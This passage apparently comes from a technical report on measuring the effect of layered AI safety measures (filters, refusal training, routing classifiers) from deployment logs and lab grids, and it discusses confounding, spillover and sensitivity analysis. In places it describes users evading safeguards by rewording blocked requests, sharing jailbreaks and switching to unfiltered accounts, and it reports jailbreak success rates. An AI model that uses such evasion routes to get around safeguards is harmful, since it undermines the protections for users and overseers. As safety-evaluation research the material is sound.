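The best way to separate a measure's effect from changes over time is to have conversations with and without the measure in the same week. Suppose the company switches on the useless measure for a random 10 percent of accounts in the first week, when 10 percent of chats are risky, and for a random 90 percent in the second week, when 5 percent are. Pooling the two weeks gives harm rates of 0.064 percent with the measure and 0.104 percent without it, an apparent fall of 38 percent. But within each week the two groups have the same expected harm rate, so adjusting for the week gives the correct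 answer of zero, even if the log doesn't show which chats are risky.

A small random holdout extends this indefinitely by leaving the measure off for, say, 1 percent of accounts. Detecting the effect of removing the filter would take about 24 million conversations, roughly 240,000 of them unfiltered, and would allow about 24 harms that the filter would have stopped. An even split would be faster, needing only 780,000 conversations, but would allow about 39 such harms. To also estimate the interaction between the filter and training, the company needs separate holdouts without the filter, without training, and without both.

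Holdout comparisons rely on the assumption that what happens in one group does not affect the other. The assumption fails if someone with two accounts uses whichever one has no filter, or if users in the holdout discover a jailbreak and share it.

**Staged rollouts.** A company can also launch a measure in one region or price tier before another and compare how harm changes in the two groups, which is a difference-in-differences design. It assumes parallel trends: without the measure, harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Stone and colleagues point out that nobody can test this directly, and that similar trends before the launch are only suggestive. They also list the assumptions that people do not change their behaviour in anticipation and that the measure does not affect groups that lack it.

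Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. Suppose harms fall from 100 to 50 per 100,000 in the region with the filter and from 20 to 10 in the region without it. The absolute drop is larger by 40 per 100,000 in the region with the filter, but the proportional drop is the same in both, which suggests that the filter did nothing. A shift in traffic mix that halves the risky share everywhere would produce almost exactly this pattern, so comparing proportional changes may often be safer for harm rates.

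Varying the order of launches across regions can supply the missing combination. If some regions get the filter first, others get training first, and a third group waits, all four combinations eventually appear. The analyst must still assume that each measure works equally well in each group. Randomizing the order across many regions makes this true on average.

Classifiers often decide which treatment a conversation gets. For example, Claude Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. If such a system compares a risk score with a fixed cut-off, requests with the same score always get the same treatment. Every propensity is then 0 or 1, so AIPW does not work.

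Regression discontinuity compares requests just below the cut-off with requests just above it. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* lists it among the designs for dealing with unrecorded confounders. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80, and 2.0 percent of requests just below it end in harm, compared with 0.3 percent just above. Rerouting then prevents about 1.7 harms per 100 borderline requests, provided that nothing else affecting harm changes abruptly at 0.80. This assumption would fail if a score of 0.80 also triggered a warning to the user. It would also fail if people reworded blocked requests until they scored below 0.80, although using only the first score in each conversation reduces that problem. The estimate does not cover requests that score far above the cut-off, such as 0.99, which may account for most of the harm the safeguard prevents.

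A service can choose the model for each conversation at random from several versions. If the versions have had different refusal training, this randomises which refusal training each conversation gets, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the user or the request. A system that sends overflow traffic to a smaller model at busy times doesn't choose at random, because busy times bring different users, though the analyst could adjust for the hour and the load. If the service chooses a new model for every message, one model's answers influence what the next model receives. Versions usually differ in more than their safety training, so the result is the effect of the whole version.

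### Panel regressions with several measures

Companies that stagger launches across many regions have panel data, with a harm rate for each region and month. Analysts commonly use a two-way fixed effects regression for such data, with a term for each region, each month, and each measure. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) shows that parallel trends are not enough to make this regression reliable, because when effects vary, it suffers from the same contamination between measures as the partially linear model.

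One of their examples has four groups and two periods. Here it is with invented harms per 100,000, a filter that does nothing, and training that works better in one region than in another:

| | Newly enabled in the second month | Change in harms |
|---|---|---:|
| Region 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| Region 2 | Filter | 0 |
| Region 3 | Training | −30 |
| Region 4 | Filter and training | −70 |

The regression estimates the filter's effect as the average of two comparisons, Region 2 with Region 1 and Region 4 with Region 3. The first gives 0 and the second −40, so the useless filter appears to prevent 20 harms. Adding an interaction term corrects the filter's coefficient to zero, but the interaction's coefficient is then −40, although the true interaction is zero. The −40 reflects the difference in how well training works in the two regions. With more periods, adding the interaction can make the contamination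 worse, as it did in the data that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille analysed.

Another of their examples applies when regions adopt different measures at different times. Suppose Region 2 adopts a filter in month 2. It prevents 60 harms that month but only 40 in month 3, because users learn to evade it. Region 1 adopts a useless measure in month 3. The regression compares the change in harms between those months in the two regions. Because harms rose by 20 in Region 2, the useless measure seems to have prevented 20 in Region 1. This error is especially likely with safety measures because attackers adapt to them.

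Their reanalysis of a study of American daycare rules shows how serious the problem can be. The study used three years of data from the 50 states and the District of Columbia to estimate how the schooling required of daycare centre directors affected the revenue of home-based competitors. When the regression included the other rules, each extra year of required schooling appeared to reduce that revenue by $0.57 million, and the result was highly significant. But the estimate was a weighted sum of 127 effects, one for each state and year with a requirement, and 83 of the weights were negative. Where the weight is negative, a larger effect moves the estimate in the opposite direction. Leaving out the other rules shrank the estimate to about $0.02 million, which was not significant, and cut the largest possible bias by a factor of almost five. Controlling for every other measure is therefore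 not always safer.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose a stricter estimator that uses only cases where one treatment changes and the others stay fixed. It compares these cases with groups that started with the same treatments and changed none of them. In the daycare data, only 5 of the 127 cases qualified, and the confidence interval ran from −0.82 to 0.81. A second version with an additional assumption used more data and gave an estimate of −0.016, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.09. If a company often changes several measures at once, very little of its log may qualify.

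### Public policies adopted together

Governments also adopt measures in bundles, which makes it harder to estimate the effect of each one. In *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) examined 13 databases covering 502 social policies, from tobacco rules to family leave. They used the other policies in each database to predict where and when a given policy was in force. For 65 percent of the policies, the others explained more than 90 percent of the variation.

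In simulations, the overlap raised the variance of the estimated effects by a median factor of 57, compared with policies adopted independently. The increase varied widely by policy. It was only 7 percent for child tax rebates, but so large for family leave that the estimates were practically useless. With the median increase, a company would need about 22 million conversations per combination, instead of 390,000, to detect the filter's removal effect.

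The overlap was greatest for state cannabis rules, many of which can exist only where cannabis is legal. Similarly, settings within an output filter matter only when the filter is on. Policies that serve as alternatives to each other, such as child tax credits and child tax allowances, overlapped less. Before paying to label harms, a company could run the same check on its own log in an afternoon by predicting each measure from the others and the date.

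Matthay, Gottlieb and colleagues (2020), in *What to do when everything happens at once*, reviewed 55 studies of social policies and found that only 17 reported checking for other policies adopted at the same time. An earlier version of the review, *Analytic methods for estimating the health effects of social policies*, describes several remedies, including restricting the study to places where the policies vary separately and evaluating the bundle as a whole. Evaluating the bundle estimates only the joint effect, but that may be all a company needs if it will always ship two mitigations together.

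Another remedy is to choose an outcome that only one of the policies should affect. To study American tax credits for low earners, one research team compared health between February and April, when most of the credits arrive, with health in the rest of the year, because other benefits have no such season. A company that launched a malware filter and a helpline banner on the same day could separate their effects by looking at malware conversations for one and self-harm conversations for the other. If harm falls by 45 percent in a category that neither measure targets, the cause is probably a change in traffic.

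Interactions are even harder to estimate, because the estimates depend on the rarest combinations of mitigations. Robalino, Sandoval and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Interactions of Forest Conservation Policies on Avoided Deforestation*, studied national parks and payments to landowners in Costa Rica. They estimated that where both policies applied, they prevented much less deforestation than their separate effects would suggest, probably because the authorities enforced each one well enough to leave little deforestation for the other to prevent. But only 53 of the 14,510 locations had both policies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

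*Strengthening tobacco control research* (Usidame Peters, McArthur and Titus, 2024) describes the evidence on interactions between tobacco policies as very limited and mixed. In one study it cites, taxes seemed to reduce social smoking only where there was no smoking ban. In another, teenagers were less likely to vape where there were both smoking bans and age limits than where there were only age limits. Researchers still know little about how these policies combine, even though states have adopted them at different times over decades. This suggests that companies should not expect to learn how their safeguards combine from their release schedules. Matthay calls randomisation the best solution and recommends randomly staggering rollouts where possible.

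### What shadow deployment adds

Shadow deployment also avoids the problem of dates. The filter records its verdicts without acting on them, so the company can see both what happened in each conversation without the filter and whether it would have stepped in. Both sides of the comparison use the same conversations, so the traffic mix is the same. With harm labels, the company can count the harms the filter would have caught and the harmless requests it would have blocked, and measure how much its catches overlap with those of the other layers.

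A shadow filter can also help detect changes in the traffic mix. If the company leaves one classifier unchanged for a year and records its score for the first message of every conversation, a drop in the scores around a launch suggests that the mix has changed. The first message is best because later messages depend on how the model answered. The classifier will still miss changes in the kinds of risk it cannot recognise.

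Shadow deployment cannot measure how people respond to being blocked. In the filter-and-training example, the shadow filter's results predict that 20 harms will remain. If 4 of the 10 users it flags reword their requests after being blocked and succeed, 24 harms remain, and the filter removes 6 instead of 10. The shadow filter also cannot be tested on answers that the model never gave. A filter tested behind one model may perform differently behind the next, and results collected with training on do not show what the filter would catch without training.

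Measures that change the answer, such as system prompts and refusal training, produce no verdict to record. The company can generate a second answer that the user never sees and compare the two. This comparison works for only one turn, because the user's next message responds to the answer they received.

A holdout can be combined with a shadow filter by running the filter silently in the holdout and actively everywhere else. The analyst then knows which conversations the filter flagged in each group. The two groups are treated identically until the filter first fires, so conversations where it never fires add only noise. Comparing only the flagged conversations would cut the sample needed to estimate the removal effect from 390,000 to about 80,000 per group, if a block always ended the attempt. If some users reword their requests and succeed, the required sample is larger, but the comparison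 includes the harms they cause, which the shadow filter alone would miss.

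## Unobserved user intent

A holdout works because it withholds a mitigation from accounts chosen at random. In ordinary use, companies often give stricter settings to users who seem likely to do harm. A user's intent is then a confounder, and it is the hardest one to adjust for because the logs don't record it.

The full text of a conversation only partly reveals the user's intent, because two people can send the same words for different purposes. A question about how a virus spreads through an office network could come from someone defending the network or planning to attack it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had an AI model classify about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the text alone. They describe intent as relatively subjective and say that their classifier marked some arguably dual-use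 prompts as malicious. In their comparison of two prompts that ask for the same technical information, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, though a benign or malicious user could have written either.

Researchers who write their own prompts can set the intent behind them, but a company cannot do this with its logs. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a benchmark of prompt sets, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Each set keeps the topic and the type of task constant, because malicious prompts taken from a different source than the benign ones may also be more specific or technical.

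### Settings that follow suspicion

Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and remove those filters after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access to certain models once suspicious activity passes set thresholds. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send high-risk traffic from its coding tool Codex to a model with weaker cybersecurity skills.

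Trusted users get looser settings. OpenAI, for example, gives vetted security professionals fewer classifier-based refusals. Like the use of stricter settings for flagged accounts, this makes strict settings look worse than they are.

The sorting is imperfect. OpenAI warns that its monitors may affect legitimate security work, and if a business customer does not give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend access for the whole organisation. These errors help an analyst because they create overlap. With perfect sorting, every malicious user would have strict settings and every innocent user would have lenient ones.

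### A useless setting that appears to cause harm

Suppose that every conversation in a log has identical recorded features. Ten percent of users are malicious, and 1 percent of their conversations end in harm. The other users cause none. The company's strict setting reaches 60 percent of malicious users and 10 percent of the others, and it has no effect on harm:

| Users | Setting | Conversations | Harmful | Harm rate |
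|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | Strict | 6,000 | 60 | 1.00% |
| Malicious | Lenient | 4,000 | 40 | 1.00% |
| Others | Strict | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Others | Lenient | 81,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All | Strict | 15,000 | 60 | 0.40% |
| All | Lenient | 85,000 | 40 | 0.047% |

The analyst sees only the last two rows, in which the setting appears to raise harm 8.5-fold even though it has no effect. If the setting instead halved harm, the strict group would have 30 harmful conversations, a rate of 0.20 percent, and the setting would still appear to raise harm more than fourfold.

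More data doesn't remove the bias. With 100,000 conversations, AIPW estimates that the useless setting adds 353 harms per 100,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 250 to 455, although the true effect is zero. With 10 million conversations, the interval narrows to about 343 to 363.

A better learner doesn't help either, because every conversation has the same recorded features. The best possible prediction is 0.40 percent for every strict conversation and 0.047 percent for every lenient one, and the best possible propensity is 15 percent for all of them. Simple averages already give these numbers. Only outside evidence, such as a randomised trial that gave a different estimate, would reveal the error.

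Comparing each user with their own past can produce the opposite error. Suppose a company tightens a user's filters after a burst of violations, when their behaviour is at its worst. Many of these users would have calmed down anyway, so a filter with no effect would seem to reduce harm. The same filter could still seem to increase harm when an analyst compares different users.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

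If the log cannot rule out a hidden confounder, the analyst can ask how much damage one of a given strength could do. This is called sensitivity analysis. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived a formula for it that works with double machine learning:

squared bias = ρ² × C_Y² × C_D² × S².

| Term | What it measures | Value for the useless setting |
|---|---|---:|
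| C_Y² | Share of the variation in harm left over after the recorded features and the measure that the confounder would explain | 0.0074 |
| C_D² | Relative gain in the average precision of predicting who gets the measure, if the analyst knew the confounder | 0.33 |
| ρ² | Squared correlation between the errors that omitting the confounder causes on the harm side and on the treatment side | 0.65 |
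| S² | A scale that the analyst can estimate from the log | 0.0078 |

Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and an on/off measure with propensity p has a variance of p(1 − p). Without knowledge of intent, the precision is 1/(0.15 × 0.85) = 7.84. When intent is known, the average precision is 0.1/(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.9/(0.1 × 0.9) = 10.42, a gain of 33 percent. S² is the leftover variance in harm, about 0.0010, times the average squared weight that AIPW gives an outcome, which is 7.84. Multiplying the four terms and taking the square root gives 0.0035, which matches the bias of 353 harms per 100,000.

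The correlation term ρ is needed because a variable can affect both the treatment and the outcome without causing bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable U sets the treatment to U² and adds U to the outcome. U explains all the residual variation in both, but its positive and negative values cancel out, so ρ is zero.

C_Y² is less than 1 percent, even though malicious users cause all the harm in the example. Only 1 in 100 malicious conversations ends in harm, so knowing a user's intent still leaves most of the variation in harm unexplained. When harm is rare, a confounder can be its most important cause and still explain only 1 percent of the variation, a share that would be minor in many studies.

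The analyst can estimate S but not the other three terms. Analysts usually set ρ² to its maximum of 1, assume upper limits for C_Y² and C_D², and report the resulting range of effects. The same cross-fitting procedure gives confidence limits for that range. Including features that predict harm makes S smaller because less variation in harm is left for a confounder to explain, but including features that predict who got the measure makes S larger because less variation in the measure is left for estimating its effect.

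An older approach, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how much the confounder could change any one user's odds of getting the measure. In the example, malicious users have 8.5 times the average odds of strict settings. If that maximum were all we knew, C_D² could be as high as about 4.1, roughly 12 times its real value. The newer formula needs only a limit on the average across users, which is easier to defend.

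### What this means for the interaction

The formula applies to any average that is a linear function of the harm rates, provided there is enough overlap. The additive interaction qualifies because it adds and subtracts four average potential outcomes.

In the filter-and-training example with four equal-sized combinations, each outcome has a weight of plus or minus 4, so the average squared weight is 16. The leftover variance in harm is 0.000475, so S = √(16 × 0.000475) ≈ 0.087. If C_Y² and C_D² were both 1 percent, a confounder could shift the estimate by up to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.087, or 87 harms per 100,000 conversations, which is more than the interaction itself (50 per 100,000). The estimate's standard error in a log of 240,000 conversations is about 18 per 100,000.

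It doesn't take an exotic confounder to come close to that limit. Suppose 5 percent of users are malicious, 1 percent of their conversations end in harm, and nobody else causes any. Neither the filter nor the training has any effect. The company gives both measures to most of the malicious users it suspects, while most of those it misses get neither:

| | Neither | Filter only | Training only | Both |
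|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of all users | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of malicious users | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Harms per 100,000 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The estimated interaction is 70 − 30 − 30 + 70 = 80 per 100,000, although the true value is zero. The analyst would conclude that each measure works well alone but that the two largely cancel each other out. Here C_Y² is 0.94 percent and C_D² is 1.0 percent.

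The robustness value is the smallest strength, equal for treatment and outcome, at which unobserved intent could reduce an estimate to zero. Strength for treatment is measured here by R_D² = C_D²/(1 + C_D²), which rescales C_D² to run from 0 to 1. The robustness value is about 0.6 percent for the interaction of 50 and about 0.3 percent for the filter's removal effect of 10, estimated from equal numbers of conversations with and without the filter. Accounting for random error would lower both values.

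### Benchmarking against recorded features

A limit of 1 percent is hard to interpret by itself, so analysts compare the hidden confounder with a feature recorded in the log. They refit the models without that feature and measure how much worse the predictions of harm and treatment become. These declines show how strong a hidden confounder would be if it were as important as the removed feature.

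Chernozhukov and colleagues did this for the effect of 401(k) eligibility on household savings. Their partially linear model gave an effect of $9,002 and a robustness value of 5.4 percent after allowing for random error. They worried about hidden differences between employers, such as how much each adds to its workers' contributions. In a plausible worst case, these differences would bias the estimate by up to $4,196 and leave the lower confidence limit at $2,497. A confounder as strong as income could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong could not.

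They also found that no recorded feature had a ρ above 0.5 in absolute value. Using 0.5 instead of 1 raised the lower limit to about $4,600. A company should hesitate to make the same adjustment, because ρ is about 0.8 in the example of the useless setting.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the travel company Booking.com studied whether adding an extra product, such as a taxi, to a hotel booking causes customers to make more accommodation bookings over the next six months. The company could not force customers to buy extras, so it used records of more than 20 million trips. The obvious hidden confounder was loyalty, since loyal customers may both buy more extras and return more often.

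The published figures come from simulated data to protect confidentiality. The estimated effect was 0.123 more bookings per customer, with a confidence interval of 0.107 to 0.139. Bach and colleagues then assumed that unrecorded loyalty was as strong a confounder as the recorded membership variables, with C_Y² at 11 percent and R_D² at 0.3 percent. This reduced the lower bound to 0.084 and the lower confidence limit to 0.071. The true effect in the simulation was 0.070, so the new lower bound was much closer to it than the original estimate, but the assumed confounding was still slightly too weak.

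With the real data, the effect could be negative under a stronger benchmark based on all the loyalty measures. The company's analysts and domain experts judged that scenario implausible and still concluded that the effect was positive. Benchmarking makes such judgements explicit, but analysts must still decide which scenarios are plausible.

This judgement is harder for a safety log. Income is a demanding benchmark because it probably affects both job choice and savings more than any hidden feature of an employer does. In a safety log, the recorded features most like intent, such as earlier flags, are the company's imperfect attempts to detect it, so there is little reason to assume that real intent is no stronger a confounder than they are.

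### Text and account history as stand-ins

An alternative is to adjust for variables that reveal intent. The most abundant source is text, which analysts usually convert into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) shows that if each document is modeled as a mixture of topics, adjusting for the average of its word embeddings is equivalent to adjusting for the mixture. This adjustment removes confounding only if the topic mixture captures the confounder. If two users ask the same question in the same words for different reasons, their mixtures are identical, and even a more advanced embedding cannot distinguish their intents.

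Embeddings can work well when the text reveals the confounder. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), ordinary recorded features explained 45 percent of the variation in a hidden confounder, and adding embeddings raised this to 85 percent. Double machine learning with boosted trees still had a bias of about 24 percent, while the best neural network reduced it to under 1 percent. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) tests adjustment on film reviews, with the reviews' own labels as the confounder. This is easier than adjusting for user intent, because a film review usually makes the writer's opinion plain.

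Partial information about intent leaves a large bias, as it did with the tag for risky chats. In the earlier example, the strict setting has no effect on harm. If a text classifier marks 80 percent of malicious conversations and 5 percent of the others, adjusting for this mark gives estimated harm rates of 0.222 percent under strict settings and 0.064 percent under lenient ones, so the strict setting still appears to raise harm 3.5-fold. If the analyst assumes that the remaining confounding is as strong as the mark, the possible effects range from about −90 to +400 harms per 100,000. This range includes the true value of zero but is too wide to guide a decision.

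Account history is more promising, partly because an analyst who knows everything the company used to choose the settings does not need to know intent. Suppose the strict setting applies with 80 percent probability to accounts with three or more violations in the past month and with 5 percent probability to the rest. Among accounts with the same number of violations, intent does not affect who gets the strict setting. Adjusting for the count therefore removes the confounding, even though the analyst still cannot identify malicious users.

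This works only if the log contains the whole rule. OpenAI's process for suspending individual users includes human review, so the log would also have to include whatever the reviewers saw. If the rule is a deterministic threshold, the analyst has to use regression discontinuity instead. Companies could avoid much of the problem by saving the exact inputs to each decision and randomising the decision in some borderline cases.

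History is also missing for many of the users who matter most. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. The company can ban accounts for several reasons, including use from unsupported regions. The count also does not show how many people returned with new accounts, which have no history.

### Outcomes the measure cannot affect

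Analysts can check for hidden confounding with a negative control, an outcome that the mitigation could not have changed. Suppose the strict setting applies only to malware requests, and the malicious users who send them also commit fraud. If fraud is 8.5 times as common under the strict setting, the setting cannot be the reason, so the users under it must differ from the others in some other way. Violations from before the setting began can also serve as a negative control.

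A negative control can sometimes correct the estimate as well. Suppose the setting halves malware harm, but that harm still appears 4.25 times as common in the strict group. Dividing 4.25 by 8.5, the ratio for fraud (the negative control), gives the true effect of 0.5. This correction also assumes that intent skews both comparisons by the same proportion.

That assumption fails if the company's suspicions are specific. If only 30 percent of the users who cause fraud get the strict setting, fraud appears 2.4 times as common in the strict group. The corrected ratio is then 4.25/2.43 = 1.75, so a setting that halves harm still appears to raise it by 75 percent. A difference in the negative control is therefore good evidence of confounding, but finding none may only mean that the analyst chose an outcome with different causes.

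### Two noisy measurements of intent

Proximal causal inference takes two imperfect measurements of the confounder, called proxies, using each to correct for the other's errors. According to *ProximalFM* (2026), the treatment-side proxy, Z, may be directly related to who gets the treatment, while the outcome-side proxy, W, may directly affect the outcome.

For a safety log, Z could be a classifier's verdict on a user's earlier conversations, which the company may have used when choosing the settings. W could be another classifier's verdict on the first message of the current conversation, provided that the company had already chosen the settings. Suppose each classifier marks 80 percent of malicious users and 5 percent of the others, and their errors are independent. The log for the useless setting then shows:

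| Setting | Z | Share marked by W | Harm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | Marked | 73.6% | 0.914% |
| Strict | Not marked | 14.2% | 0.123% |
| Lenient | Marked | 38.1% | 0.441% |
| Lenient | Not marked | 5.8% | 0.010% |

The analyst plots the harm rate against W's share and draws a straight line through the two strict rows. W marks 12.5 percent of all conversations, and at that share the line gives a harm rate of 0.100 percent. The line through the two lenient rows gives the same rate, so the estimated effect is zero. This is correct, even though neither proxy is accurate and nobody has identified any malicious users. With several measures, the analyst would repeat this for each combination and calculate the interaction from the results.

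Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, list the conditions this requires. Once intent and the recorded features are known:

- the two proxies must be independent of each other;
- W must not depend on the treatment;
- Z must not depend on the outcome, given the treatment.

Both proxies must also carry information about the confounder. If Z is almost unrelated to it, W's share barely changes between the two rows, and small errors change the line's slope a lot.

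Chen and colleagues derived their proxies from medical notes written before treatment. They gave two kinds of notes about each patient, such as nursing notes and heart-scan reports, to two language models and asked whether the patient probably had a certain medical condition. Taking both proxies from the same text violates the first condition. In a fully simulated test with a true effect of 1.3, using separate texts gave a bias as low as 0.004, while using the same text gave biases of 0.107 and 0.130. With real notes and simulated outcomes, two models also did better than one, perhaps because a single model's tendencies affected both answers.

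Nobody can fully test the conditions without observing the confounder. As a rough check, Chen and colleagues calculate the odds ratio between the proxies, which measures how strongly they are associated, and stop unless its confidence interval is entirely between 1 and 2. In their experiments, the cases that passed had low bias. In one case that failed, the patients' lung cancer had influenced both sets of notes, and in another, the proxies were right only about half the time. The upper limit depends on the field. The two valid proxies in the table above have an odds ratio of about 16, so a limit of 2 would reject them.

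Chat logs could easily violate these conditions. For example, a security researcher might write about attacks in every conversation, which would link the two proxies through the person's job as well as their intent. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also assume that the text affects only the proxies, but a chatbot's reply depends directly on the user's message. The broader theory allows W to affect the outcome, but it requires that the message not depend on the settings.

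Other methods relax some of these requirements. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) learns a short summary of the recorded features and proxies that makes the treatment groups comparable. The analyst does not have to assign each proxy a role, and the method avoids an unstable step in standard methods that gets harder with many proxies. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect AI labels of the same hidden category and can treat that category as a cause or as an outcome. Neither method can recover information about intent that the proxies do not contain.

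### When users react to the measures

We have assumed so far that each user's intent is fixed, but a blocked user may rephrase the request, change accounts or leave. Frauen and colleagues point out that users, models and tasks adapt to one another over time, so past logs become less informative about future deployments.

Text may therefore no longer be a reliable proxy for intent. If malicious users respond to strict filters by writing more carefully, the filters will make their messages look more innocent. Adjusting for those messages then compares careful malicious users under strict filters with ordinary users under lenient ones. Chen and colleagues prove that using two proxies also fails if both come from text written after treatment. The text has to predate the filters, but a user who has had strict filters for a year has no recent text from before them.

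Another consequence is spillover, where the measures applied to one conversation change what happens in another. Bach and colleagues explicitly assume no spillover in their estimates. The notation Y(a) has this assumption built in, because it lets a conversation's outcome depend only on its own combination of measures.

Take the filter without refusal training, which cuts harms from 100 to 40 per 100,000 conversations. Suppose the company enables it for a random half of accounts. Half of the 60 users it blocks try once more from an account without the filter, and succeed:

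| | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---:|
| Accounts with the filter | 40 |
| Accounts without the filter | 130 |
| Apparent effect | 90 |
| Filter on for everyone | 52 |
| Filter off for everyone | 100 |
| True effect of a full launch | 48 |

The 30 successful second attempts are counted as harms in the unfiltered group, so the filter appears to prevent 90 harms. After a full launch, these second attempts would also go through the filter. If it again stopped 60 percent of them, 12 would succeed and the filter would prevent 48 harms in total. The estimate from the comparison would therefore be nearly twice the effect of a full launch, even though the company assigned the filter at random and there is no confounding.

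Sensitivity analysis does not cover this error, because its formula describes the bias from a missing variable and assumes there is no spillover. An estimate could have a high robustness value and still be wrong by a factor of two.

The usual remedy is to treat and analyse larger groups. If people mostly switch between accounts within the same organisation or region, the company can give the whole group one setting and count all the harm within that group. It can also enable the filter for 10 percent of accounts in some regions, half in others and all in the rest, to see how harm changes with coverage. Grouping makes the estimates less precise, because a thousand conversations in one organisation count as a single unit. It also still misses users who move to another company's chatbot.

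## Laboratory experiments on stacked safeguards

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher chooses a set of prompts and runs each one under every combination of safeguards, so hidden intent cannot bias the comparison. The researcher also observes the potential outcomes that are missing from a deployment log. There are no users to rephrase a blocked request or switch accounts. But the effects may differ for the prompts that real users send.

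### Two filters in all four combinations

Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested a filter on the user's message and a filter on the model's answer. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, and people labelled the prompts and answers. Microsoft's moderation service acted as the filter in both places:

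| Input filter | Response filter | Harmful answers shown | Rate | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Off | Off | 46 | 3.68% | 0 |
| On | Off | 16 | 1.28% | 41 |
| Off | On | 30 | 2.40% | 26 |
| On | On | 12 | 0.96% | 65 |

The additive interaction is 12 − 16 − 30 + 46 = +12 harmful answers, or 0.96 percentage points. Removing the input filter from the full stack would let through 18 more harmful answers, and removing the response filter would let through 4 more. The ratio interaction is about 1.15, so multiplying the two filters' miss rates gives nearly their joint miss rate. The correlation between their misses is 0.15, but 46 harms are too few to distinguish that from zero.

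Only 2 safe prompts triggered both filters, so their false blocks almost add up, while the harmful answers they prevent partly overlap. Adding the response filter to the input filter would block 24 more safe prompts and prevent 4 more harmful answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found a similar imbalance between a filter and a model. An input filter cut the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 73.2 to 2.4 percent, but it also blocked 24 safe prompts, while the model itself refused only three of the safe prompts that got past the filter.

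Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 public prompts, with a different filter, answers from GPT-5, and AI graders instead of people. They found 75 harmful answers with no filter, 16 with the input filter, 35 with the response filter and 11 with both. The additive interaction is +35 answers, or 0.62 percentage points, and the ratio interaction is 1.47. The filters overlapped in both tests, but multiplying their separate effects would have given a much less accurate forecast in this one.

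The experiments also tested rewriting flagged answers instead of blocking them. In the human-labelled test, the response filter flagged 120 answers. Reviewers judged 117 of the rewritten versions safe and relevant, and the share of prompts that got a useful answer rose from 85.7 to 95.0 percent. The number of harmful answers stayed at 30 because the filter had not flagged any of them. A separate review found that some rewritten answers about self-harm had lost the crisis-line details in the original, which a harm label would not show.

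### Grids of instructions and filters

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 settings on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The settings combined four safety instructions in the system prompt, each on or off, with a classifier that was off, "mild" or "strict". When on, the classifier replaced any answer that scored above a cut-off with a stock refusal. The cut-off was 0.5 in mild mode and 0.8 in strict mode, so strict mode blocks less despite its name. The study ran each setting on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

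| Setting | Malware requests judged harmful | Jailbreaks judged harmful | Harmless prompts judged harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No safeguards | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| Mild filter | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| All four instructions | 50% | 96% | 32% |
| Both | 40% | 90% | 22% |

For malware, the additive interaction is 40 − 44 − 50 + 48 = −6 points, which would mean that the filter and the instructions strengthen each other. But each setting had only 50 prompts, so the standard error could be as large as 14 points.

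A full grid allows better estimates than this because the analyst can average each effect over all the other settings. Abdulkadir highlights that the strict filter alone cut malware successes from 48 to 38 percent. Across the 15 sets of instructions with results for both the strict filter and no filter, the average cut is about 3 percentage points. The mild filter looked weaker when tested alone, but its average cut across all 16 sets is about 6 points. If a company picked the setting with the best result in such a small test, its choice would mostly reflect chance.

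The labels are a bigger problem, since Abdulkadir used the same classifier as filter and judge. The classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, so a malicious prompt can make even a stock refusal look harmful. If the judge's cut-off was also 0.5, every "success" under the mild filter must have been a stock refusal, because the filter had already replaced every answer that scored higher. Abdulkadir's proxy for false refusals, the last column, is also unreliable. It counts harmless prompts whose final answer the classifier flagged, and that number can fall when the filter blocks more harmless answers.

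Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025), in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, tested only one kind of safeguard, instructions to the model. They gave GPT-4o all 128 possible combinations of seven instructions and asked it to rate résumés or predict which defendants would reoffend. They compared the ratings with experts' ratings and the predictions with what the defendants later did, so the study measures accuracy, not harm. To save money, they queried GPT-4o on a sample of cases and trained a small model to imitate its answers on the rest.

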